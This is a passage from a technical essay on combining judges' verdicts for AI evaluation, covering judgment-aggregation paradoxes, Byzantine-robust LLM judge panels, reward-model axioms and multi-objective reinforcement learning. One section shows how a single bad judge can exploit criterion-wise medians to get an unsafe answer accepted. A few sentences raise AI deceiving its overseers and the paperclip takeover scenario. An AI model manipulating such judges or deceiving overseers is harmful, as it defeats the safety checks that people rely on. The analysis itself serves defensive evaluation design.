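The table proves this for three judges. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with the same number of supporters must get the same group verdict. Three claims have two supporters each: the referral is clear, the advice is not dangerous, and the answer is unsafe. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because it calls the answer safe while holding that the referral is unclear and the advice is dangerous.

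For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts both criteria and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three claims, so the argument still works. With an even number of judges, suppose half accept a criterion and half reject it. The criterion and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or reject both.

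Weakening the conditions allows few additional rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that doesn't require the rule to treat all judges alike or all claims alike. The rule must still decide each claim separately and respect unanimous verdicts. If the claims are connected closely enough, the only rules that meet these requirements copy the verdicts of one fixed judge. The claims in the table are connected more loosely, so rules that give several judges a veto also meet them.

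### Ways out and their costs

The panel can vote on each criterion and derive the final verdict from the results, or vote only on the final verdict. Both procedures give up systematicity, but they make different errors. In the example with ten criteria and 5% errors, voting on the criteria rejects 7% of safe answers, while voting on the final verdict rejects 35%. If an answer violates one criterion and each judge misses the violation 5% of the time, voting on the criteria accepts about 0.7% of such answers, and voting on the final verdict accepts about 0.3%.

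The result of voting on criteria also depends on how the rubric divides them. Suppose one judge notices a wrong dose, another notices a drug interaction that the assistant overlooked, and the third notices neither. Two of the three judges would fail the answer on a single criterion for dangerous advice, but if the rubric has separate criteria for doses and interactions, two of the three would pass it on each. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which claims should serve as premises, and nothing in logic settles the choice.

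A panel could instead leave some claims undecided. List and Pettit report that the group's verdicts are consistent if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of the judges support, where k is the number of claims, counting a claim and its negation as one. For ten criteria and a final verdict, k is 11 and the threshold is about 91%, so fewer than one judge in eleven disagrees with each accepted verdict. Even if the dissenters on all eleven claims are different people, they can't make up the whole panel, so at least one consistent judge agrees with everything the group accepts. But a panel of eleven or fewer would need unanimity on every claim, and many claims would remain undecided.

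Safety teams can also let any judge veto. An answer then meets a criterion only if every judge agrees that it does, and it is safe only if every judge calls it safe. These verdicts never conflict when safety means meeting all the criteria. This procedure violates systematicity because it treats "safe" and "unsafe" differently, but a safety team may want that difference. *Classification aggregation* (2026) describes a result showing that any rule that respects unanimity and always keeps the final verdict consistent in this way must give a veto to each member of some fixed group of judges. Vetoes can cause many false alarms. If three judges each assess ten criteria, with an independent 5% chance of error on each judgment, only 21% of safe answers would pass.

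### Cycles among criteria

Contradictions can also arise when a developer compares several options. Suppose there are three versions of the assistant, and the developer prefers whichever scores higher on most criteria.

| | Referral | Harm avoidance | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Version B | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Version C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Version A beats version B on referral and language, B beats C on referral and harm avoidance, and C beats A on harm avoidance and language. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785, and here the criteria take the place of voters. If the developer compares two versions and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of comparison determines which version is released.

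Every grade in this table could be correct, even though a cycle in a judge's rankings usually suggests a mistake. The cycle comes from comparing versions by how many criteria each wins. It can occur only with three or more criteria, because with two, a version has a majority only if it wins on both.

A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, since it gives each version a single number. With equal weights, all three versions total 12. If harm avoidance counts double, B wins with 17 points against 16 for C and 15 for A. But a weighted sum requires knowing how many points on one criterion equal a point on another, and grades that are only ordered don't provide that information. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to rules that use only the order. With three or more options, if such a rule always produces a ranking, places one option above another whenever every voter does, and compares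 any two options without regard to the others, it must follow a single voter, or here a single criterion.

### One scale and two scales

When judges grade an answer on a single scale, the majority verdicts at different thresholds are always consistent, because they match the verdicts of the median judge. If five judges give grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median grade is 3, so a majority accepts "at least 3" and a majority rejects "at least 4".

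*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) extends this to panels whose judges can be lined up so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. A panel meets this condition if its judges can be ranked so that each is at least as strict as the next on every criterion. Its majority verdicts then can't contradict each other, so the paradox can arise only when different judges are stricter on different criteria.

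Medians also limit the influence of a single unusual judge. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three LLM judges' scores. Averaging them instead would have changed more than half the scores by over 0.05 on the two parts of the rubric that require the most professional judgment.

With two or more scales, a majority may no longer have a stable favourite. Political scientists study this as *spatial voting*, in which each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Suppose a committee votes on the assistant's referral and question settings, each now ranging from 0 to 10. The emergency doctors (E) want (7, 3), the general practitioners (G) want (5, 7) and the product team (P) wants (3, 3).

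Whatever the committee chooses, two of the three groups would both prefer a different option. If the choice doesn't lie on the line segment between two groups' ideal points, the nearest point on that segment is closer to both. The three ideal points form a triangle, and no point lies on all three sides, so every choice is off at least one of these segments.

A series of majority votes can therefore lead to any outcome. The table shows four votes in a row and each group's distance from its ideal point.

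| Settings | E | G | P | Groups that prefer this to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | |
| (5, 3) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | E and P |
| (7, 4) | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | E and G |
| (2, 6) | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | G and P |
| (3, 0) | 5.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 | E and P |

A majority supported every step, but all three groups are worse off at the end than at the start.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, in the standard case, a choice is stable only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. A slight change in one voter's views can destroy that balance. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that, when preferences depend on distance and there is no stable choice, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

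McKelvey's theorem doesn't imply that real committees will wander like this, because somebody has to propose each step, and members who look ahead can refuse to take the first one. The result also depends on proposals that change several settings together. If the committee votes on one setting at a time, it can settle on the two medians, (5, 3), because no majority wants to change either setting alone. The theorem concerns people who want different things, so it doesn't imply that judges estimating the same facts will fail to agree.

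### When some judges are arbitrarily wrong

An LLM judge may malfunction, or an attacker may control it. *Byzantine vector consensus*, a problem from distributed computing, asks how many judges a panel needs if up to f of them can behave in any way at all, including telling different colleagues different things. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, require the honest judges to agree on one vector of d scores within the convex hull of their own vectors, so that the result is always a blend of honest judgments. If all judges can exchange messages and the messages arrive on time, the smallest panel that can guarantee this has

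max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

judges.

The need for 3f + 1 judges when f may be bad comes from how judges communicate, and it applies even to a single score. Suppose a procedure worked for three judges, A, B and C, one of whom may be bad. Place six honest judges in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′, and let each follow the procedure as if its two neighbours were the rest of the panel. A, B and C grade an answer 1, and the others grade it 5. Any two neighbours see exactly what they would see on a panel of three whose other member is bad and imitates the rest of the ring. B and C must therefore agree on 1, and A′ and B′ must agree on 5. But C and A′ are also neighbours, so they must agree with each other, which is impossible. With f bad judges, the same argument applies to three groups of f, so 3f judges are too few.

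A panel scoring d criteria needs at least (d + 1)f + 1 judges if f of them may be bad. To see why, suppose one judge may be bad and the panel has only d + 1 members. Each of d judges gives a 1 on a different criterion and 0 on the others, and the last judge gives 0 on everything. Any of them could be the bad one, so the result must lie in the convex hull of the remaining score vectors whichever judge we leave out. If we leave out the only judge who gave a 1 on referral, the result must have a 0 on referral. The same is true of every criterion, so all the scores must be 0. But if we leave out the last judge, the scores in each remaining vector add up to 1, so the scores in the result must too, which is a contradiction. If f judges may be bad, assigning f judges to each of these d + 1 vectors gives the same contradiction, so (d + 1)f judges are too few.

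Adding one more judge removes the contradiction. If we form every group that leaves out f judges, any d + 1 of these groups leave out at most (d + 1)f judges in total, so at least one judge belongs to all d + 1 of them. By Helly's theorem, the convex hulls of all the groups then share a point, and the honest judges can agree on it.

With two bad judges, the formula gives a minimum of 7 judges for one score (the larger of 7 and 5) and 23 for ten scores (the larger of 7 and 23). If a trusted program collects all the scores, bad judges can't tell different judges different things, so only the geometric requirement remains. One score then needs 5 judges, but ten scores still need 23.

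### Medians score by score

A panel can avoid needing the larger number of judges by agreeing on each score separately. Seven judges are then enough to withstand two bad ones, however many scores there are. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains that this guarantees only that each agreed score lies between the lowest and highest honest scores. The resulting vector lies in a box around the honest vectors but may be far from any weighted average of them.

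Vaidya and Garg give an example in which judges report probabilities for three outcomes. The honest judges report (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). A panel that agrees on each number separately could settle on 1/6 for all three. Each number is within the honest range, but they add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

When there are three or more scores, protecting every pair of them jointly requires as many judges as protecting the whole vector. *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus* (Xiang and Vaidya, 2018) shows this for the requirement that each pair of agreed scores lie in the convex hull of the honest judges' pairs. With two bad judges and ten scores, a panel needs seven judges to protect each score separately and 23 to protect either every pair or the whole vector.

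Allowing the result to miss the convex hull by a fixed distance doesn't reduce the number of judges needed either, because the theorem allows arbitrarily large scores, which make any fixed distance negligible. That argument doesn't apply to a scale from 1 to 5. A tolerance that grows with the honest judges' disagreement helps a little. Xiang and Vaidya show that with one bad judge and ten scores per judge, 11 judges are enough instead of 12 if the result may miss the hull by a ninth of the largest distance between two honest judges' score vectors.

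The weaker guarantee can matter for safety. Suppose a trusted program takes the median of three judges' scores separately for referral and harm avoidance, and an answer needs at least 4 on referral and 3 on harm avoidance to pass. Two honest judges give (5, 2) and (2, 5), so both reject the answer. A bad judge can deliberately produce the doctrinal paradox by giving (5, 5). The medians are then (5, 5), and the panel accepts the answer with the top score on both criteria.

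Staying within the convex hull wouldn't fully prevent this, because the blend (4, 3) of the two honest vectors also passes. It preserves a conclusion the honest judges share only if every blend of their vectors leads to the same conclusion. This holds when every honest vector meets all the thresholds, or when every one falls short of a required weighted total. But when honest judges reject an answer for different reasons, a blend of their vectors may pass. If wrongly accepting an answer is the main danger, a majority vote on the final verdict is safer, and here it would reject the answer two to one.

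All these numbers also depend on a realistic value of f, the maximum number of bad judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels of LLM judges behave like only two or three independent voters because their errors are correlated. If most of 23 judges shared a flaw, the number of bad judges would exceed the limit of two.

### Voting rules inside reward models

A reward model trained on many people's preferences also combines judges, even if nobody has chosen a voting rule. Developers usually fit it by minimising a *loss*, a penalty summed over all comparisons. If a person prefers response a to response b, the common Bradley–Terry loss adds

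ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the reward. The penalty is small when a has a much higher reward than b.

Social choice theorists judge such rules by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. Under *Pareto optimality*, if everyone prefers a to b, a must get the higher reward. Under *pairwise majority consistency*, if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rewards must follow that ranking.

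The majority preferences may not form a ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that a reward model can represent them if and only if they contain no cycle. If three people rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. 159 responses can be divided into 53 separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one group contains a cycle is above 95%. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance also approaches 100% as the number of responses grows in a more general model, where some responses tend to rank higher than others. People who mostly agree will produce fewer cycles than these random rankings.

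Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that standard losses can violate both axioms even without cycles. Their proof is for linear reward models, which compute a response's reward as a weighted sum of its features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) applies the result to written principles by treating each principle as a voter. A response can then get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

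They explain the failure with a one-voter example. Suppose the features are detail and caution, the squares of their weights must add up to 1, and the voter values caution ten times as much as detail. Response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so the voter ranks A first, C second and B last. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in detail. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on detail, and C ends up below B. The limit on the weights is artificial here, but disagreement between several voters creates a similar limit, because large differences in reward incur large penalties from the voters who disagree.

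More flexible reward models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. The number of responses in these worst-case examples grows with the model's flexibility. The construction for polynomials uses eight responses for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The theorems don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary training data.

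Pareto optimality can be restored for linear rewards if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and the two responses in each comparison are equally far apart. For weights of a fixed size, each voter's loss then depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the voter's. If the model ranks a unanimous comparison wrongly, tilting its weights towards the unanimous choice reduces the angle to every voter's weights, and so reduces the total loss. The best-fitting model therefore can't make such an error. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering all directions may require new comparisons.

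Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with this data, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there. If 51% of the votes come from one principle and 49% from another, the axiom requires the model to follow only the first, and a small shift in the votes would require the model to switch entirely to the second.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce the axioms directly with a linear program that requires the preferred response to win by a fixed margin in every unanimous or majority comparison. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method drops enough majority comparisons to break them but keeps all the unanimous ones. Since a linear reward may be unable to meet these requirements, the program can adjust each response's reward separately, keeping the total adjustment as small as possible. The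 adjusted rewards satisfy both axioms whatever the voters' preferences are.

The adjustments exist only for responses in the training data, so a new response gets the linear reward alone, which can still violate the axioms. A second program therefore also penalises comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on 500 questions. For each question, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences, compared with 0.4% and 1.7% for the linear part of the new model. Both models ranked statements from their training data, so the experiment doesn't measure how well either axiom holds for new statements.

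## Vector rewards in reinforcement learning

Scoring one answer at a time can miss how a conversation develops. The health assistant may ask several questions before it gives advice, and an early mistake can make the later advice worse. Reinforcement learning describes such a sequence as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the process is in some *state*, such as what the user has reported so far. The assistant takes an *action*, such as asking about medication or referring the user to a hospital, and receives a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

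Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe the version with several objectives, where each step returns d rewards instead of one. A policy π then has d scores,

Jᵢ(π) = E[Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over everything random, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A developer can ask for:

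- *The best weighted sum*: the policy with the largest w₁J₁ + … + w_dJ_d, for chosen weights.
- *A Pareto-optimal policy*: one for which no other policy is at least as good on every score and better on one.
- *The best policy within limits*: the one with the largest J₁ among those with J₂ ≥ c₂, …, J_d ≥ c_d. A process with such limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*.

### How often one version beats another

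Pareto-optimality requires neither weights nor limits, but it rules out less as the number of scores grows. Suppose two versions of the assistant have random, independent scores with no ties. The probability that one of them is better on all d scores is 2/2ᵈ, which is 1 for a single score, one half for two scores and 1 in 512 for ten.

With a hundred such versions and two scores, about five are Pareto-optimal on average. With ten scores, the chance that any of the other 99 versions beats a given one on every score is at most 99/1,024, so on average at least 90 of the hundred are Pareto-optimal. Correlated scores make comparisons easier, and if all ten rise and fall together, one version is best on every score.

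A Pareto-optimal version can also be useless or dangerous. An assistant that refuses every question is Pareto-optimal if every more helpful version sometimes gives dangerous advice.

### What weights miss

Combining scores into a weighted sum makes any two versions comparable, but it can rule out a balanced version whatever the weights. Suppose three versions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on helpfulness and harm avoidance. If helpfulness has weight w and harm avoidance has weight 1 − w, the versions' totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced version never has the highest total, even though neither of the other versions matches or beats it on both scores.

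As the number of criteria grows, a balanced version needs higher scores to get the highest weighted total. Suppose ten versions each score 0 on a different criterion and 1 on the other nine, and an eleventh scores 0.85 on all ten. If the ten weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.1 or less, so the version that fails only on that criterion totals at least 0.9. The balanced version always totals 0.85, so under any weights the highest total goes to a version that fails one criterion completely.

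The developer could also send half of all conversations to the (1, 0) version and half to the (0, 1) version. This mixture averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced version on both scores. But if every answer has the same scores as its version, half the users get a helpful, dangerous answer and the other half get a harmless, useless one. The mixture is better only if the developer cares about averages and not about individual answers.

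A developer who cares about each answer can combine that answer's scores before averaging across answers. If the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, as in the OpenAI training method described by Yuan and colleagues, the balanced version has an average reward of about 0.2 per answer and the mixture has an average of zero. The reward is still a single number, but it is not a weighted sum of the scores.

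### Checking several limits together

In *model checking*, a program examines a mathematical model of a system and proves whether the system can meet a requirement. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to several requirements, each of which sets a minimum probability for some event. In their first example, a policy chooses one of three actions, which reach two goals with these probabilities:

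| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a policy must reach goal 1 with probability at least 0.3 and goal 2 with probability at least 0.6. No single action meets both requirements, so the policy must randomize. Choosing a₃ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4 reaches the goals with probabilities 0.3 and 0.62.

Weights don't single out this policy either. With weights of 0.375 and 0.625, a₂ and a₃ both total 0.5, and so does every mixture of them. If the weights change slightly, one of the two actions alone has the highest total. A method that only maximizes a weighted sum is therefore not guaranteed to return a mixture that meets the requirements.

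For processes with many steps, Etessami and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for solving problems with linear constraints. In the basic case, each requirement is about reaching a goal, and the unknowns are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. For every state that isn't a goal, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, counting a start there as an arrival. The probability of reaching a goal is a linear function of these unknowns, so each requirement adds one linear constraint. A solution gives a policy that, in each state, chooses actions in proportion to their expected counts. If there is no solution, no policy meets all the requirements.

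Ten requirements that each set a minimum take one linear program with ten extra constraints, and the computing time is polynomial in the size of the model. A rule with the same number of parts can take much more work if it contains "or". If the assistant can satisfy each of the ten parts in either of two ways, there are 1,024 combinations, and a checker may have to try them all.

Meeting some requirements also takes memory. Suppose a system can keep returning to one task or move permanently to another, and the developer wants each task to continue forever with some positive probability. A policy that never randomizes can achieve only one of these outcomes, and one that flips a coin at every return will eventually leave the first task permanently. To make both outcomes possible, the policy has to flip the coin once and remember the result.

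These proofs apply to the model, so they are only as reliable as its states and probabilities. Developers could write down such a model for a short triage protocol, but free-text conversations have far too many possible states to list.

### Listing the trade-offs

A developer may want to see all the Pareto-optimal results before choosing any limits. Etessami and colleagues show that even with two goals, the number of corners on the exact curve of these results can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

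In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) therefore allow a small error. For every possible option, their list must contain one that is at least as good on every score, to within a factor of 1 + ε. They prove that such lists exist by dividing the range of each score into intervals whose ends differ by that factor, then keeping one option from each combination of intervals that contains any.

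One score needs no intervals, because the list can keep the option in each box that is best on that score. If scores range from 1% to 100% and ε is 10%, each of the other scores has 49 intervals. The list then has at most 49 options for two scores, 2,401 for three and about 1.6 quadrillion for ten.

Actual lists can be much shorter. *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) constructs problems where a list that is exact on one score must grow with (1/ε)^(d − 1), while a single option is enough if every score may be approximate.

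Finding a short list also gets harder with more scores. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) describes a method for two scores that finds a list at most twice as long as the shortest one, if a program can efficiently answer certain yes-or-no questions about the options. With three or more scores, according to *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008), a method can guarantee the list's length only if the list is allowed a larger error than the shortest list it is compared with.

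The difficulty of optimizing several scores depends on the kind of options available as well as the number of scores. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis consider scores that are linear functions of the chosen option. If any blend of two options is also an option, and the number of scores is fixed, then all the trade-offs can be approximated efficiently exactly when the best option for a single score can be. If the options are separate, the problem can be hard with only two scores. Finding the quickest route through a network is easy, but finding the quickest route within a toll budget is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can always solve it unless P = NP. Linear programming can handle several requirements at once because random policies can be blended.

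### Preparing for every weighting

The developer may not need a list if they can compute a suitable policy once they know the weights. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study how much experience this takes. Their agent first explores an unfamiliar process without knowing the weights, and records where each action leads. It then receives a set of weights and must find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data.

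For a process with S states, A actions and H steps per run, their method needs on the order of

min(d, S) · H³SA / ε²

runs, up to logarithmic factors, for the weighted total to be within ε of the best possible. They also prove that every method needs at least on the order of min(d, S) · H²SA / ε² runs in the worst case. Ten scores therefore take about ten times as many runs as one, if the process has at least ten states. The number of weightings on a fine grid grows exponentially with d, but as with earlier union bounds, the number of runs depends on its logarithm, which is proportional to d.

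The number of states limits this increase. In a process with six states, a hundred scores require no more runs than six scores, up to constant and logarithmic factors, because the agent already has enough data to plan for any reward. If the weights are fixed and known in advance, the problem is no harder than with a single reward.

Wu and colleagues also consider weights that change from one run to the next, possibly chosen by an adversary. After K runs, the average loss compared with the best policy for each run's weights is proportional to √(min(d, S)/K), so reaching the same average loss with ten scores again takes about ten times as many runs as with one. In general, no single fixed policy can achieve this.

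These results also cover nonlinear rules that turn each step's scores into one bounded number, as long as a small change in the weights changes that number only slightly. They don't cover limits on a policy's average scores. The number of states also appears separately in the formula, so free-text conversations would require an enormous amount of experience even with one score.

### Is one number enough?

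The *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. The lecture *Reward 2022* (2022) attributes it to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defends a different claim, that maximizing a reward in a sufficiently rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities.

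Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had given openings, tactics and endgames separate objectives, and struggled to integrate them. AlphaZero learned to balance them because winning required it. Silver and colleagues add that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also solves its special cases.

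In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a scalar reward can be enough for abilities such as learning and imitation. But they regard vector rewards as the general case, since a scalar is a vector with d = 1. They point out that weighted sums miss some trade-offs, and that an agent that sees only the total has little basis for adapting when people's priorities change. An agent that records each score can learn about other priorities while it follows the current ones.

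Vamplew and colleagues also see a danger in maximizing a single number. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward for every round pebble it collects and eventually builds a corporation to collect them. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. With a separate score for each objective, people could identify which trade-off led to a harmful decision and correct it, though Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive the people overseeing it.

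A separate safety score doesn't by itself remove the danger, because a policy that maximizes a weighted sum may still give up safety for enough pebbles. AlphaZero's success is evidence about how abilities develop, but it doesn't settle whether a single number can express what a developer wants.

Skalse and Abate address that second question. They consider rules that rank policies by their d scores, and prove that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if it is the ranking of some weighted sum. To see why, compare two policies that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) with an equal mixture of them:

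| Rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Mixture (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Count the scores of at least 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximize the second score, with the first at least 0.5 | 0 | Not allowed | 0.5 |

Each of these rules ranks the mixture either above both policies or below both. No single reward can do this, because it gives the mixture the average of the two policies' values.

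A weighted sum also fails to reproduce strict priority, where the second score matters only if the first is tied. Suppose referral has priority over harm avoidance and gets 100 times the weight. A policy that raises average referral by 0.001 and lowers average harm avoidance by 1 then has a lower total, even though it ranks higher under strict priority. With a larger weight, the same conflict occurs at smaller differences in referral.

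Weights can enforce priority between individual grades because these differ by whole steps. On scales from 1 to 5, a weight of 5 on referral is enough to put it ahead of harm avoidance, where grades differ by at most 4. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a similar idea to train search agents, adding a bonus of at most 0.25 for retrieving useful material. The bonus can't lift a completely wrong answer (score 0) above a fully right one (score 1), but it can lift an answer that scores 0.6 above one that scores 0.8.

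Defenders of a single reward can reply that Skalse and Abate's theorem asks for too much, because it requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate themselves show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They answer that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. A developer would also need to know the desired behaviour already to design a reward that makes it optimal.

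A better defence is that limits can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose the developer wants the most helpful assistant that gives dangerous advice in at most 1% of answers:

| Deployment | Dangerous advice | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.5% | 60% |
| Version B | 1.5% | 90% |
| Half A, half C | 0.25% | 35% |
| Half B, half C | 0.75% | 50% |

Version C never gives dangerous advice and is helpful 10% of the time. The developer prefers A to B when the chosen version would handle every conversation, but prefers B to A when C would handle half of them. C would handle the same conversations whichever version is chosen, so it is odd that including C reverses the preference.

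The *independence axiom*, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choice under uncertainty, rules out such reversals. Preferences that satisfy all these axioms amount to maximizing the expected value of one number. Skalse and Abate explain that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds an axiom to determine when that number can come from a reward at each step.

The developer could avoid the reversal by replacing the limit with a fixed penalty for each dangerous answer. But someone would then have to decide how many helpful answers are worth one dangerous one. A regulator may reasonably prefer a limit because it doesn't require that decision and testers can check it by sampling.

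Skalse and Abate also dispute the claim by Silver and colleagues that a single reward can represent aversion to risk. A cautious developer may prefer a policy that always earns 5 over one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second earns more on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors γ of at least 0.5, no reward based on the current state and action can express the standard forms of this preference in every environment.

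The developer can avoid this problem by adding the total earned so far to the state. The same method works for a nonlinear rule that combines ten totals from one conversation. But if each total has five levels, recording all ten can multiply the number of states by nearly ten million, so exploring the process takes far more runs.

Other goals depend on what could happen, not only on what does. A developer might want users to be able to reach a human clinician at every point in a conversation, whether or not they do. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can express such a goal in any one known environment, but in general no single reward expresses it in all environments. To write the reward, the developer would have to work out in advance which states leave the user unable to reach a clinician.

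### Thresholds for helpfulness, honesty and safety

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously*, apply the case against a single reward to language models. They set separate thresholds for helpfulness, honesty and safety, which together define an acceptance region. In their view, current training works well in the interior of this region but fails near its edges, where the requirements conflict. For example, giving a security expert code to analyse software vulnerabilities would be helpful but may be unsafe.

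This region is separable, but training a model to refuse more often may change all three scores, so the question is again whether any model can meet all the thresholds together.

Bao and colleagues argue that weighted sums can't reach some Pareto-optimal compromises and allow helpfulness to make up for serious safety violations. The first argument is weaker for average scores because language models usually sample their words at random. If a model can imitate any mixture of two policies, its possible average scores form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal result maximizes some weighted sum, although other results may tie with it. The second argument doesn't depend on whether the set is convex, and it supports methods such as Safe RLHF, which keeps a separate safety cost below a limit during training.

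They also cite a finding that about 40% of the code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, contained exploitable vulnerabilities, and blame this on training with a single reward. The figure alone doesn't establish the cause, since a model can also learn to write insecure code from its training data.

They discuss the objection that their proposal merely restates multi-objective reinforcement learning. They reply that multi-objective methods take the objectives and the rule for combining them as given, while developers also need legitimate ways to choose and revise both. For example, a linear program can show that a policy meets a 1% limit on dangerous advice, but not that 1% is the right limit.

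In 2025, Qiang He and Setareh Maghsudi published a method for training language models on several objectives. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of objectives, while an earlier method's grows with the square of that number. The method is guaranteed to converge to a *Pareto-stationary* point, where, to a first approximation, no small adjustment to the model improves every score at once. This is weaker than Pareto-optimality and doesn't ensure that the model meets any threshold. For example, an assistant that refuses every question can be Pareto-stationary, because no adjustment can make its advice less dangerous.

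## Experiments on judges: binary, graded and multi-criterion scoring

Rewards, acceptance rules and sampling bounds all depend on a judge's scores. The theory mostly assumes that these scores are correct, or that the judge's errors are rare and independent. Experiments on human and LLM judges can test whether scores become less reliable when the scale has more levels, whether scores on ten named criteria measure ten different things, and whether a second judge catches the first one's mistakes.

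### HealthBench's binary criteria

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses what has become a standard design for judging open-ended answers. Physicians write the criteria, and a grader marks each one as met or not met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria.

For 34 shared criteria, HealthBench also records how several physicians judged the same answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Most answers had two verdicts per criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, and in 25.8% on criteria about emergency referrals.

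These rates need a comparison with chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in 35% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* rescales agreement so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For HealthBench this gives roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36, so one-bit verdicts on written criteria can still be hard to reproduce.

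Differences in how strict the physicians were explain little of this disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained between 4% and 7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the user's question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Some of that pattern is arithmetic, because if only half the physicians accept an answer, the other half must disagree with them.

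HealthBench reports that its model grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Agreement with a single physician is therefore a poor way to compare good graders.

### Human raters on safety labels

Few studies directly compare yes-or-no labels with grades. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that Mallinar and colleagues split graded health rubrics into yes-or-no criteria, and that agreement between raters rose. But they also kept only the criteria most relevant to each question, which may account for some of the increase.

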